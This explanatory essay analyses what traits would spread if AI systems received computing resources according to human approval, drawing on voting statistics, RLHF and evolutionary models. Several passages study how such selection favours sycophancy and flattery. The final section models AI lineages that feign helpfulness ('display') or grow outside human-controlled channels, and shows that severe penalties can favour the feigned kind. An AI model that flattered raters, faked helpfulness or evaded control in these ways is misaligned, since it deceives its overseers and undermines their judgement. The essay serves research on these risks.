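# What Would Spread If AI Systems Received Resources According to Human Approval

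## What it means to allocate AI resources by human approval

Approval allocation is any rule that gives AI systems more computing power or a larger share of users the higher people rate them. Suppose a public computing centre hosts ten AI assistants, and each starts with a tenth of the processors. Each month, people use the assistants and vote on their answers, and the centre then redivides the processors according to the votes. After the first month, a well-liked assistant might go from 10% to 14% and an unpopular one might drop to 6%. With more processors, an assistant can serve more people, or its developers can train a bigger successor.

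Voters collectively decide what a good assistant is like, one answer at a time, so no central authority has to. Traits (measurable tendencies of an AI system) that tend to win votes become more common in the answers the public gets. These may include accuracy, but also length, a confident tone, or agreement with what the user already believed. The rule uses only the votes, so it doesn't distinguish between these traits. Predicting which traits would spread requires knowing which ones raise ratings and how strongly the rule responds when they do.

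### The parts of the rule

A working rule must specify who rates the AI systems, what the raters see, how their ratings combine into one number, how that number determines each system's share of the resources, and how often the shares change.

The best-known voting system for AI answers is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where anyone can compare language models for free. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three each. About 77% of the conversations were in English. These voters chose to visit a site for comparing models, and schoolteachers or paid experts might well vote differently.

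*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes a site where a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side and votes for one, calls a tie or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations don't influence it. Chai Research, the company behind a chatbot app, instead has users talk to a single model and asks for a thumbs-up after a certain number of messages or when they leave. In both designs, people judge what is on the screen, usually before they could learn whether the advice worked.

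The simplest way to combine ratings is to have everyone give one to five stars and use the average as the system's approval score. But one person may give four stars to an answer that another would give three, so an assistant that happens to get lenient raters scores higher for no good reason. Chiang and colleagues saw no way to hold so many different people to one grading standard, so they asked only which of two answers was better.

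Pairwise votes need a statistical model to turn them into scores. The usual one is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each system $m$ a score $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that $m$ beats a rival $m'$ at

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}.$$

Suppose assistant A wins three votes in four against B, and B wins two in three against C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, and the gaps between the scores are the natural logarithms of those odds, 1.10 and 0.69. With C fixed at 0, B scores 0.69 and A scores 1.79. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A beats C at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two. On the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, C scores 0, B scores 120 and A scores 311. Elo updates the ratings after every contest, whereas a Bradley-Terry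 fit uses all the votes at once. Arena published Elo scores at first, then switched to Bradley-Terry scores because, according to Chiang and colleagues, they are better for statistical estimation.

Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so ten poor assistants could receive exactly the same scores as ten excellent ones. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the votes for "both are bad". It adds an imaginary bad model with a score of zero and measures the real models against it. Bradley-Terry also assumes that all systems can be ranked on a single scale. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

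More people use an assistant that has a large share of resources, so it collects more votes, good and bad, and a rule that counted only favourable votes would reward it for already being large. Means and Bradley-Terry scores avoid this because they depend on the rate of favourable judgements, not the number. Uneven exposure can still distort them. LMArena, as the site was called for a time, deliberately showed new models more often. Chiang and colleagues also showed some pairs more often than others, and corrected for this by weighting each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair.

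How a centre converts scores into shares matters as much as the voting. If it divides its processors among A, B and C in proportion to their odds (6 to 2 to 1), they get 67%, 22% and 11%. A winner-takes-all rule gives A everything. If the same public instead rated them 4.4, 4.0 and 3.6 stars on average, and the centre divided the processors in proportion to the stars, the shares would be 37%, 33% and 30%. The voters could hold the same opinions in all three cases, but the rules differ in selection pressure, which is how strongly a difference in a trait changes a system's share in the next round. Even mild pressure can add up over many rounds.

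Trying to please as many voters as possible naturally leads to winner-takes-all. Frick and colleagues worked out the best policy for a router, a program that passes each prompt to one of several models. The router should always choose the top-scoring model for that kind of prompt if it fits within the cost limit, and mix models only if it doesn't. In January 2025 their router took first place on Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader, which on the Elo scale means winning about 54% of votes against that model.

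A rule that changes the shares monthly responds faster than one that changes them yearly, but it bases each decision on fewer votes, so more of the budget shifts by chance.

### Three routes by which a liked trait spreads

A trait that voters like can become more common through reallocation, imitation or training. All three can happen at once, but they have different effects and require different evidence.

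Reallocation moves users or processors between systems without changing the systems themselves. Some products already do this in part. Arena's *Introducing Max* presents a router, built on more than five million votes, that sends each prompt to the most capable model for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI kept training that router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness, so approval was one influence among several. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Reallocation by itself can only spread behaviour that some system already has, and it stops once the favourite system has the whole budget.

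In imitation, developers look at what won and build something like it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of web browsers. Users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. A trait that people like can spread this way even if the system that first had it gains no share. Chai Research has made imitation easy with its Chaiverse platform, where outside developers submit chatbots and app users rate them. The company publishes a leaderboard, lets anyone download the feedback, and pays cash prizes by rank.

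In training, the votes change a system directly. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and much of the evidence about what raters reward comes from it. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers learn one from people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard form, in which the probability that a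 person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score for each answer instead of each system. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as "increasing the probability of preferred answers" and making the others less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, since a model optimised too heavily for reward starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some methods, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls direct alignment algorithms, skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons themselves.

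The approval signal can be inferred from people's behavior instead of a deliberate vote. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from how people used the Chai app, then used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer, without any change to the underlying language model. A longer conversation may mean that a chatbot is more useful or merely that it is harder to leave, and conversation length doesn't show which.

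Training differs from reallocation in two ways. It needs no rival systems, because the competition is between possible answers from a single model. It is also harder to undo, because a habit trained into a model is copied along with the model, whereas a centre can return to equal shares in an afternoon.

### Why this is selection

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ in their traits, those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that these conditions don't specify what does the selecting. They are met just as fully when a breeder chooses which dogs reproduce as when a hard winter kills the less hardy animals.

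The ten assistants also meet these conditions. They vary in accuracy, length of answer, readiness to agree and much else. Successors resemble predecessors because developers reuse data, code and training methods, and often start from the previous model. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, tools, policies and adapters (add-on weights) among the things that can persist from one version of an AI agent to the next. Heritability is how far a successor keeps the traits for which its predecessor was chosen. Biology sets it in animals, but developers largely set it in AI systems, and they can make it very high by copying the predecessor or low by starting afresh.

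Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define reproduction for AI systems in terms of computing power. The individual is an "AI instance", a fixed amount of compute large enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances with the same heritable policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes months to a year, and offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle. The assistant that went from 10% to 14% of a fixed budget therefore left 1.4 offspring per instance, and the assistant that fell to 6% left 0.6. Because shares of a computing budget are equivalent to the frequencies of types in a population, the same mathematics applies to both.

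Researchers disagree about what this kind of selection would produce. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems, and he notes that a product gains users both by being useful and by only appearing useful. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders get the traits they want, and that many dogs are meek because people bred them to be. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes this further and argues that AI is selected for being useful, which makes it submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering. This is reassuring about the risk of AI systems seizing power, but less reassuring about their honesty.

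Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Approval allocation is a breeder scenario, but its selectors lack the foresight that the argument from domestication relies on. Dog breeders know what animal they want and keep the puppies that come closest, whereas a voter comparing two answers about a tax form has no view on what assistants should be like in five years and does not know that the vote affects this. This is closer to what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed just by favouring the specimens they like. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which applies to voters too. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly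 argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding AI under human control can go wrong, because people can test complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and rare catastrophic failures may never show up in the tests.

The analogy to evolution is loose in places. Boudry and Friederich observe that AI developers borrow ideas across lineages and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas textbook evolution works through small inherited changes. Developers can also anticipate a popular but harmful trait and remove it, so the votes determine the outcome only to the extent that developers let them.

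### What stands in for the missing experiment

Full approval allocation is hypothetical. No one has repeatedly divided a computing budget among many competing AI systems according to public ratings while letting the winners shape their successors. Chaiverse is perhaps the closest example. Its founder told Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter, that each submitted model is shown to 5,000 users for rating. But Chaiverse rewards high-ranking models with prize money rather than computing power, and Chai usually shows raters the newest models rather than the best liked.

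The evidence therefore comes from several kinds of work, each covering part of the process. Mathematical models such as Lo and Zhao's can follow populations for many generations, but they have to assume how people give out rewards. In experiments where crowds voted on evolving music and images, the votes affected which pieces reproduced, though the pieces were far simpler than an AI assistant. Research on tired raters and on how people rate AI answers measures how people vote, mostly without letting the votes shape a next generation. Simulated markets include competition but often simulate the voters too. The record of real products involves real users, but it also reflects everything else the companies were changing at the time.

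## The arithmetic of selection by ratings

Suppose voters prefer assistant A to assistant B in 55 of every 100 comparisons, and each starts with half the processors. After each round of voting, the computing centre multiplies A's share by 55 and B's by 45, then rescales both so that they add up to 100%. After one round, A has 55%. Each round multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by 55/45, so it grows to about 1.5 to 1 after two rounds, 7.4 to 1 after 10 and 55 to 1 after 20. By then A has 98% of the processors, although voters still prefer B in 45 of every 100 comparisons.

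Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator rule. If system $i$ has share $p_i$ and its multiplier, or fitness, is $f_i$, its share in the next round is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}.$$

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, give an exact solution for any number of competitors. After $t$ rounds,

$$p_i(t) = \frac{f_i^{\,t}\, p_i(0)}{\sum_j f_j^{\,t}\, p_j(0)}.$$

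The number of rounds is an exponent, so even a slight preference eventually produces a large lead. At 51 to 49, A would need about 100 rounds to reach 55 times B's share. Hendrycks points out that the outcome depends on the number of generations rather than calendar time. Twenty monthly rounds take less than two years.

The lead compounds only because each round starts from the shares the last one produced. If the centre ignored the old shares and divided the processors 55 to 45 every month, the lead would not grow.

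Training can follow the same rule inside a single model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on the outputs of its own that people pick. Its example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the JourneyDB dataset collects only the enlarged pictures. A model trained on that dataset will produce more of the popular kinds. If users could choose from infinitely many candidates, each retraining would multiply the frequency of an output $x$ by $e^{r(x)}$, up to rescaling, where $r(x)$ is its reward. The ratio between two outputs' frequencies would therefore change by the full Bradley-Terry odds, as in the example of A and B.

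The process is slower with only two candidates, because both are often of the same kind and choosing between them changes nothing. In an evenly split model, a 55 to 45 preference for one kind raises its share to 52.5% after one round and 73% after ten, compared with 88% after ten rounds under the replicator rule.

### Selection and transmission

The replicator rule assumes that A stays the same from round to round. If successors differ from their predecessors, a trait can become more or less common for a reason that has nothing to do with votes. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two causes:

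$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here $z$ is a system's value for some trait, $w$ is its fitness, a bar means an average, and $\Delta$ means a change. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if systems with more of the trait gain share. The expectation is the transmission term, the average difference in the trait between successors and their predecessors, weighted by the predecessors' fitness.

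In an invented example, assistant A cites sources in 60% of its answers and assistant B in 40%, so with equal shares the average is 50%. Voting moves the shares to 55% for A and 45% for B, which raises the average to 51%. Both developers then release successors that write shorter answers and have citation rates 3 percentage points lower. Selection has added 1 point and transmission has removed 3, so the average falls to 48% even though voters favoured the assistant that cited more.

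*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated the same thing with songs. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 new singers each learned from five singers in the previous generation. Singers with complex songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, so selection favoured complexity. But the learners forgot some of the surprising turns and replaced them with more obvious ones. Copying lost more complexity than selection added, so songs became simpler in every generation. Nettle also ran a version in which learners preferred simple songs and copied them without bias, and another in which they chose teachers at random but simplified what they heard. The graphs of average complexity looked almost identical in all three.

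A trend alone is therefore not enough to identify its cause. If assistants became more flattering over several years, the cause might be ratings or an unrelated change in training data. Ratings might even have been holding flattery back. Researchers have to measure the two terms separately. Eriksson and Coultas did this in an experiment on disgusting stories, which Nettle describes. They measured selection by recording which stories people chose to read, and transmission by recording how people changed the stories when retelling them. Both favoured disgust. By contrast, in DarwinTunes, a public experiment in evolving music, listeners exerted selection but copying had no consistent bias.

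The Price equation is true by definition for any population and any trait. It describes a change that has already happened and does not predict future changes, because the covariance may be different in the next generation.

### One rating and two traits

Plant and animal breeders use the breeder's equation to forecast how much a trait's average will change in one generation. Firmat and Litrico (2022), in *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance*, give its simplest form as $\Delta\bar{z} = h^2 S$. $S$ is how far the selected parents are above the population average, and $h^2$ is the heritability, the fraction of the variance in the trait that is genetic. If the parents are 10 points above average and the heritability is 0.5, their offspring should average 5 points above the old mean.

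For several traits at once, the equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{G}\boldsymbol{\beta}.$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ gives the selection pressure on each trait, meaning how much fitness changes when that trait changes and the others stay fixed. The matrix $\mathbf{G}$ contains the heritable variance of each trait and the covariances between traits. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives an equation of this form from the selection term of the Price equation by regressing fitness on the traits. He shows that many learning algorithms likewise multiply a push towards better performance by a matrix that sets how far each parameter can move.

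The following numbers are invented. Suppose that raters care about two traits of an assistant, its usefulness and its agreeableness, and that a rating gives usefulness a weight of 0.6 and agreeableness 0.4. Fitness rises in step with the rating, successors fully inherit both traits, and the traits vary independently with a variance of 1 each. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta \text{usefulness} \\ \Delta \text{agreeableness} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

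Usefulness improves faster, as the raters would want. Now suppose the variance in usefulness falls to 0.1, perhaps because the unhelpful assistants have gone or because every developer's assistant can now handle everyday questions. The raters keep the same weights, but usefulness now gains only 0.06 per round, while agreeableness still gains 0.4. The share of the rise in ratings that comes from usefulness falls from 69% to 18%, because the assistants now differ mainly in how agreeable they are.

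This doesn't have to be permanent. If one developer makes its assistant much more useful, the variance in usefulness rises and ratings can again reward usefulness, as long as raters can tell the difference.

### Correlated response

The example assumes that usefulness and agreeableness vary independently. If they don't, selection on one also changes the other, which breeders call a correlated response. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, splits the change in a trait into a direct part, which comes from the trait's own variance, and an indirect part, which comes from its covariances with other traits under selection.

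Suppose the more agreeable assistants tend to be less useful because they are reluctant to correct mistakes. With the usefulness variance still at 0.1 and the covariance at −0.2, usefulness changes by $0.1 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = -0.02$ and agreeableness by $-0.2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.4 = 0.28$. Each round, the assistants get higher ratings but become slightly less useful, even though raters value usefulness most.

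Selection may itself produce such trade-offs. According to *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (Weller, Gershoni and Ezra, 2022), gene variants that improve two desired traits at once should spread first under long-term selection, so that most of the remaining variation helps one trait at the expense of the other. Similarly, AI developers would first adopt whatever makes answers both more useful and more pleasant, such as clearer writing. After that, many of the remaining ways to please a user might involve leaving out something the user needs to know.

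Dairy cattle show how large a correlated response can be. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, report that the annual milk yield of American Holsteins rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. Over the same period, the time cows needed to conceive increased by about 30 days. Better feed or housing can't explain these changes, because the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected herd since 1964 under the same conditions as a herd selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected herd but followed the national trends in the selected one. Breeders weren't selecting for low fertility, but they had no official genetic evaluation of it until 2003, so fertility declined for decades while they selected on other measurements.

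The cattle are good evidence that selecting on one measurement can damage another trait, but they can't show which traits of AI systems are linked. That depends on how developers build the systems, and a developer who notices a harmful link can try to break it, for example by training an assistant to disagree politely.

### Noise

Ratings are noisy, and noise slows selection. Firmat and Litrico also write the breeder's equation as $\Delta\bar{z} = \sigma_G\, h\, \bar{\imath}$, where $\sigma_G$ is the spread of heritable differences, $\bar{\imath}$ is the intensity of selection, and $h$ is its accuracy, which equals $\sigma_G$ divided by the total spread of the scores. If the random variance in a single vote is nine times the variance between systems, the accuracy is 0.32, and selection on single votes is about a third as fast as selection on perfect scores. Averaging 9 votes per system raises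 the accuracy to 0.71, and averaging 81 raises it to 0.95.

Random errors slow the response of every trait in the same proportion, so they don't favour agreeableness over usefulness. But raters who know they can't check an answer may give less weight to how useful it seems. If the weight on usefulness falls from 0.6 to 0.3, agreeableness gains more even when the variances are equal. If most raters make the same error, such as mistaking confidence for knowledge, collecting more votes only makes the selection for confidence more precise.

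Noise can also eliminate systems that are no worse than the others. Ten equally good assistants will still get slightly different scores, and if the centre allocates resources by those scores, some assistants will shrink and disappear by chance. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, note that this effect, which biologists call genetic drift, can remove a population's variety when selection pressure is low, and that drift is faster in small populations. Ten assistants is a very small population. When many systems are ranked, the top system's score also tends to be partly luck.

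### Speed and the variety that remains

Allocation rules differ greatly in how quickly the best candidate takes over the population. Goldberg and Deb compared rules used in genetic algorithms, which are programs that evolve solutions to a problem. One rule, proportional selection, gives each candidate an expected number of copies proportional to its fitness. Another, tournament selection, draws a few candidates at random, copies the best of them, and repeats until the next generation is full.

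They calculated the takeover time, the number of rounds until copies of the best candidate fill all but one place. With $n$ candidates whose fitnesses are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, proportional selection takes about $n \ln n - 1$ rounds, and tournaments of size $s$ take about $(\ln n + \ln \ln n)/\ln s$. For 256 candidates, proportional selection takes about 1,400 rounds, tournaments between pairs take about 10, and tournaments of 16 take fewer than 3.

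Proportional selection slows down because the weak candidates disappear first. If the best two remain, with fitnesses of 1.000 and 0.996, the better one gains only 0.4% on the other per round. A tournament always goes to the better candidate, however small the margin. Votes on AI answers are somewhere in between, since voters split almost evenly when two assistants are nearly equal. Having more competitors in each tournament also speeds up selection by raising the selection pressure, as Miller and Goldberg describe in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*.

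A winner-takes-all rule is the extreme case. Giving the whole budget to one of ten assistants eliminates all the variation between systems in a single round. If the assistant won by chance, or if voters later change their minds, the centre has no alternative to fall back on. The winner's other traits take over too, including ones that no voter noticed. Goldberg and Deb describe this in genetic algorithms, where features with little effect on fitness become universal because they happened to occur alongside important ones early on.

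Proportional rules preserve variety for longer, but left alone they lead to the same result. Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round of retraining on picked outputs raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least an amount proportional to its variance. As the model concentrates on what people like, the variance shrinks towards zero and improvement stops. The model then produces only the best-liked of the outputs it could produce at the start. As with reallocation, further progress requires variation from another source.

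A steady supply of other material prevents this collapse. If the centre in the first example reserved a tenth of its processors each round and split them equally between A and B, A would level off at 79% instead of approaching 100%. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, studied the equivalent for retraining, in which developers mix a fixed set of reference data into every round. Their analysis allows for raters who are noisy and disagree with one another. Without reference data, the model still settles down, but a small change in what people reward can lead to a completely different final model. For example, if two kinds of answer are almost equally popular, the slightly better-liked kind eventually takes over completely, so a tiny shift in taste can reverse the result. They proved that the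 result is stable if the reference data make up more than $1 - 1/K$ of the total, where $K$ is the number of candidates shown. This is more than half for pairs and more than three quarters for sets of four, though smaller amounts may also work.

These results assume that people's tastes stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, any distinct kind of output can take over if it starts out common enough and close enough to what users already like. Which kind wins may therefore depend on the starting conditions. With enough reference data, the model and the users' tastes reach the same final state wherever they began.

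### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The two-trait example shows how this can happen without anyone cheating and without any change in how people rate. The invented cases give:

| Case | Variance in usefulness | Covariance with agreeableness | Change in usefulness | Change in agreeableness | Correlation between rating and usefulness |
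|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits vary equally | 1 | 0 | +0.60 | +0.40 | 0.83 |
| Usefulness varies little | 0.1 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.40 | 0.43 |
| Little variation and a trade-off | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.20 |

When the variances are equal, the rating has a correlation of 0.83 with usefulness, so someone who checked it then could reasonably recommend allocating processors by it. But selecting on the rating tends to reduce the differences in usefulness that made it informative. In the last case, higher-rated assistants are less useful on average, which a study validating the ratings in the first year would not detect.

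More rounds of selection also give more weight to any mistakes in the measure. Ferbach and colleagues showed that, with unlimited candidates to choose from, $t$ rounds of retraining on selected outputs give the same model as RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for moving away from the starting point, so the penalty after ten rounds is a tenth of what it is after one. They also tested repeated retraining on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a classifier's confidence to decide which generated images to keep, and found that retraining amplified the classifier's biases.

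The arithmetic doesn't make this outcome inevitable. Ratings can remain a good guide for many rounds if developers keep finding ways to make assistants more useful, raters can recognise the improvements, and agreeableness doesn't interfere.

### What the equations assume about inheritance

Each equation requires some form of inheritance, so how well the equations fit AI systems depends on how a liked trait spreads. The simplest case is reallocation, which leaves the systems themselves unchanged. Inheritance is then perfect, and the replicator rule applies directly as long as voters' preferences hold steady.

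Heritability between a model and its successors depends on how much developers reuse, so researchers have to measure it. They could take several models and check whether the most flattering ones have the most flattering successors. If they don't, ratings could favour flattery strongly without making the next generation any more flattering.

The equations also require clear parentage. Nettle argues that human culture often lacks it, because people influence one another back and forth, and an idea with many sources has no identifiable parents. AI systems can have the same problem. A new model may learn from its predecessor, from a rival's published methods and from web pages that other models helped to write. This makes it hard to count any one system's offspring, and so to calculate its fitness.

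Even when parentage is clear, researchers need accurate values of $\mathbf{G}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ to use the breeder's equation. Firmat and Litrico can treat the selection pressures as known because plant breeders choose them, but in approval allocation the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would result from voters' habits, and researchers would have to estimate them from the votes. The variances and covariances in $\mathbf{G}$ can also change abruptly when developers redesign a system, so values measured in one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

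## When approval favours real benefit and when it favours the appearance of it

Suppose one assistant uses a tenth of its computing power to check its answers against sources, while a rival uses that power to serve more users instead. The rival grows faster unless raters notice the difference. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao calculated how accurate people's judgements and how large their rewards must be for the assistant that checks to win.

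### When rewards cover the cost of helping

In their model, an AI instance either uses a fraction $c$ of its resources to help people or is self-directed and puts all of them into its own growth. People reward a helpful instance with probability $s$, called the targeting accuracy, and mistakenly reward a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. If $s$ is 1, they reward every helpful instance and no self-directed ones. If it is 0.5, rewards don't depend on behaviour. Each reward is worth $B$, measured relative to what a self-directed instance earns in a normal cycle without one.

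If those normal earnings are 1, a helpful instance ends up with $1-c+sB$ on average and a self-directed one with $1+(1-s)B$. Helping does at least as well when

$$1-c+sB \;\ge\; 1+(1-s)B, \quad\text{or}\quad (2s-1)B \ge c.$$

When this condition holds, selection favours lineages that always help. A centre with a fixed budget would scale both amounts by the same factor, so the condition would stay the same.

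The factor $2s-1$ is the gap between a helper's chance of a reward and a non-helper's. Suppose helping takes a tenth of what an assistant normally receives ($c=0.10$). If raters are perfectly accurate, the reward must be at least 0.10. At 80% accuracy the gap is 0.6, and the reward must be at least 0.17. At 55% accuracy the gap is 0.1, and the reward must be at least 1.0, so each reward at least doubles what an assistant normally receives. At 50% accuracy the gap is zero, and no reward is large enough.

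Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, by which animals evolve to help others if the benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper loses. In both cases, the benefit has to come back to those that carry the helpful trait. Suppose accurate medical answers make the public healthier and richer, and the public then pays for more processors. Careless assistants get a share of the new processors too, so the accurate ones gain no advantage. AI systems that depend completely on people may therefore gain nothing by helping them.

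The model assumes that raters do no worse than chance and that they make both kinds of error equally often. Either assumption could fail for votes on AI answers. Raters might approve 90% of helpful answers and 80% of unhelpful ones. The gap between those rates would be 0.1, the same as at 55% accuracy in the model. If the unhelpful answers were also flattering and won approval 95% of the time, the gap would be −0.05, and larger rewards would make helpfulness disappear faster. How strongly people prefer flattery is therefore one of the most important things to measure for approval allocation.

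### Partial help as insurance

Helping can also survive when it uses more resources than it brings in. Copies of one AI model share weights and data centres, so a software fault or power failure can stop all of them at once. In the mathematical model, such a shock occurs with probability $p$ in each cycle of training and deployment, and people then choose which instances to restore, with the same accuracy $s$. Helping in normal times uses up some of an instance's resources but can improve its chance of being restored after a shock.

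Suppose each cycle has a 5% chance of a shock, targeting is perfect and normal cycles bring no rewards. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, after which nobody restores it. A lineage that always helps is fully restored but gives up 10% of its growth in every normal cycle. One that helps half the time gives up 5% and gets half of its instances back. Because growth compounds, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins, and here that is the one that helps half the time. After 100 cycles it typically outnumbers the lineage that always helps by about 5 to 1.

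Without rewards in normal cycles, the best share of helpful action is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for restoration that people give to non-helpers by mistake. The third subtracts for the lineage's ability to restore itself, $h_A$, relative to what people can restore, $h_H$.

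In the example, lowering the accuracy from 100% to 80% cuts the helpful share from 50% to 18%, and the share falls to zero at about 74% accuracy. But at 80% accuracy, a small reward of 0.10 raises the share to 96%, even though it offsets only 60% of the disadvantage of helping. The helpful share may therefore be high even when the public can't fully offset that disadvantage.

This insurance depends on AI systems needing people after a failure. With a 2% chance of a shock and a cost of 0.10, help disappears once a lineage can restore about a fifth as much as people can, however accurate people are. Lo and Zhao describe two ways help could disappear. A lineage may invest in its own recovery, and selection abruptly switches to favouring that investment once it gives more protection per unit of resources than helping does. Or the AI population may grow until a fixed amount of human support is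 spread too thinly to be worth earning.

The insurance also works only if copies of a lineage can act differently in the same cycle. If they all do the same thing, the best policy is either always to help or never to help. In the 5% example, always helping is then better only if accuracy is about 88% or higher.

Much of this may not apply to approval allocation. After an outage, engineers usually restore whatever customers have paid for, without holding a vote. A public computing centre could tie restoration to ratings, but a company with its own data centres would not need voters' approval to recover. The condition for ordinary rewards is therefore the more relevant result.

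Selection may also favour some help, but too little for humans to survive. In the model, helpful AI activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, with no rewards and no ability for AI to restore itself. Selection favoured some help in 7.9% of them, but enough to meet the model's requirement for human survival in only 2.4%. A reward of 0.20 raised the second figure to 36.4%. Nobody has measured the real parameter values, so Lo and Zhao chose illustrative ranges, and the percentages are not real-world probabilities. But the increase indicates that the model's results depend heavily on the reward, $B$, which an allocation rule can set directly.

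### When looking helpful beats helping

So far, a self-directed system could gain approval only by luck. Lo and Zhao also consider systems that work for approval, in a version of the model where people withhold resources from any system they judge to be self-directed, which reduces its growth by a fraction $\pi$. People misjudge 10% of self-directed systems and 10% of those that comply by actually helping. Compliance reduces growth by 0.10. A third type stays self-directed but uses display, meaning that it looks helpful without being so. Display reduces growth by 0.15, and raters never see through it. There are no shocks or rewards.

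| Type | Growth | Mild penalty (0.1) | Medium penalty (0.3) | Severe penalty (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | $1-0.9\pi$ | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | $0.9(1-0.1\pi)$ | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Display | $0.85$ | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |

Compliance beats open self-direction when the penalty exceeds about 0.123, but it beats display only when the penalty is below about 0.556. Severe penalties favour display because they fall on the honest systems that people misjudge, while display avoids them altogether. The model's "escape" type, which gives up 0.20 to grow outside the channels people control, never wins in this example.

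If people misjudged fewer than about 5.6% of systems, no penalty would be too severe. If they misjudged more than about 27%, no penalty would make compliance win.

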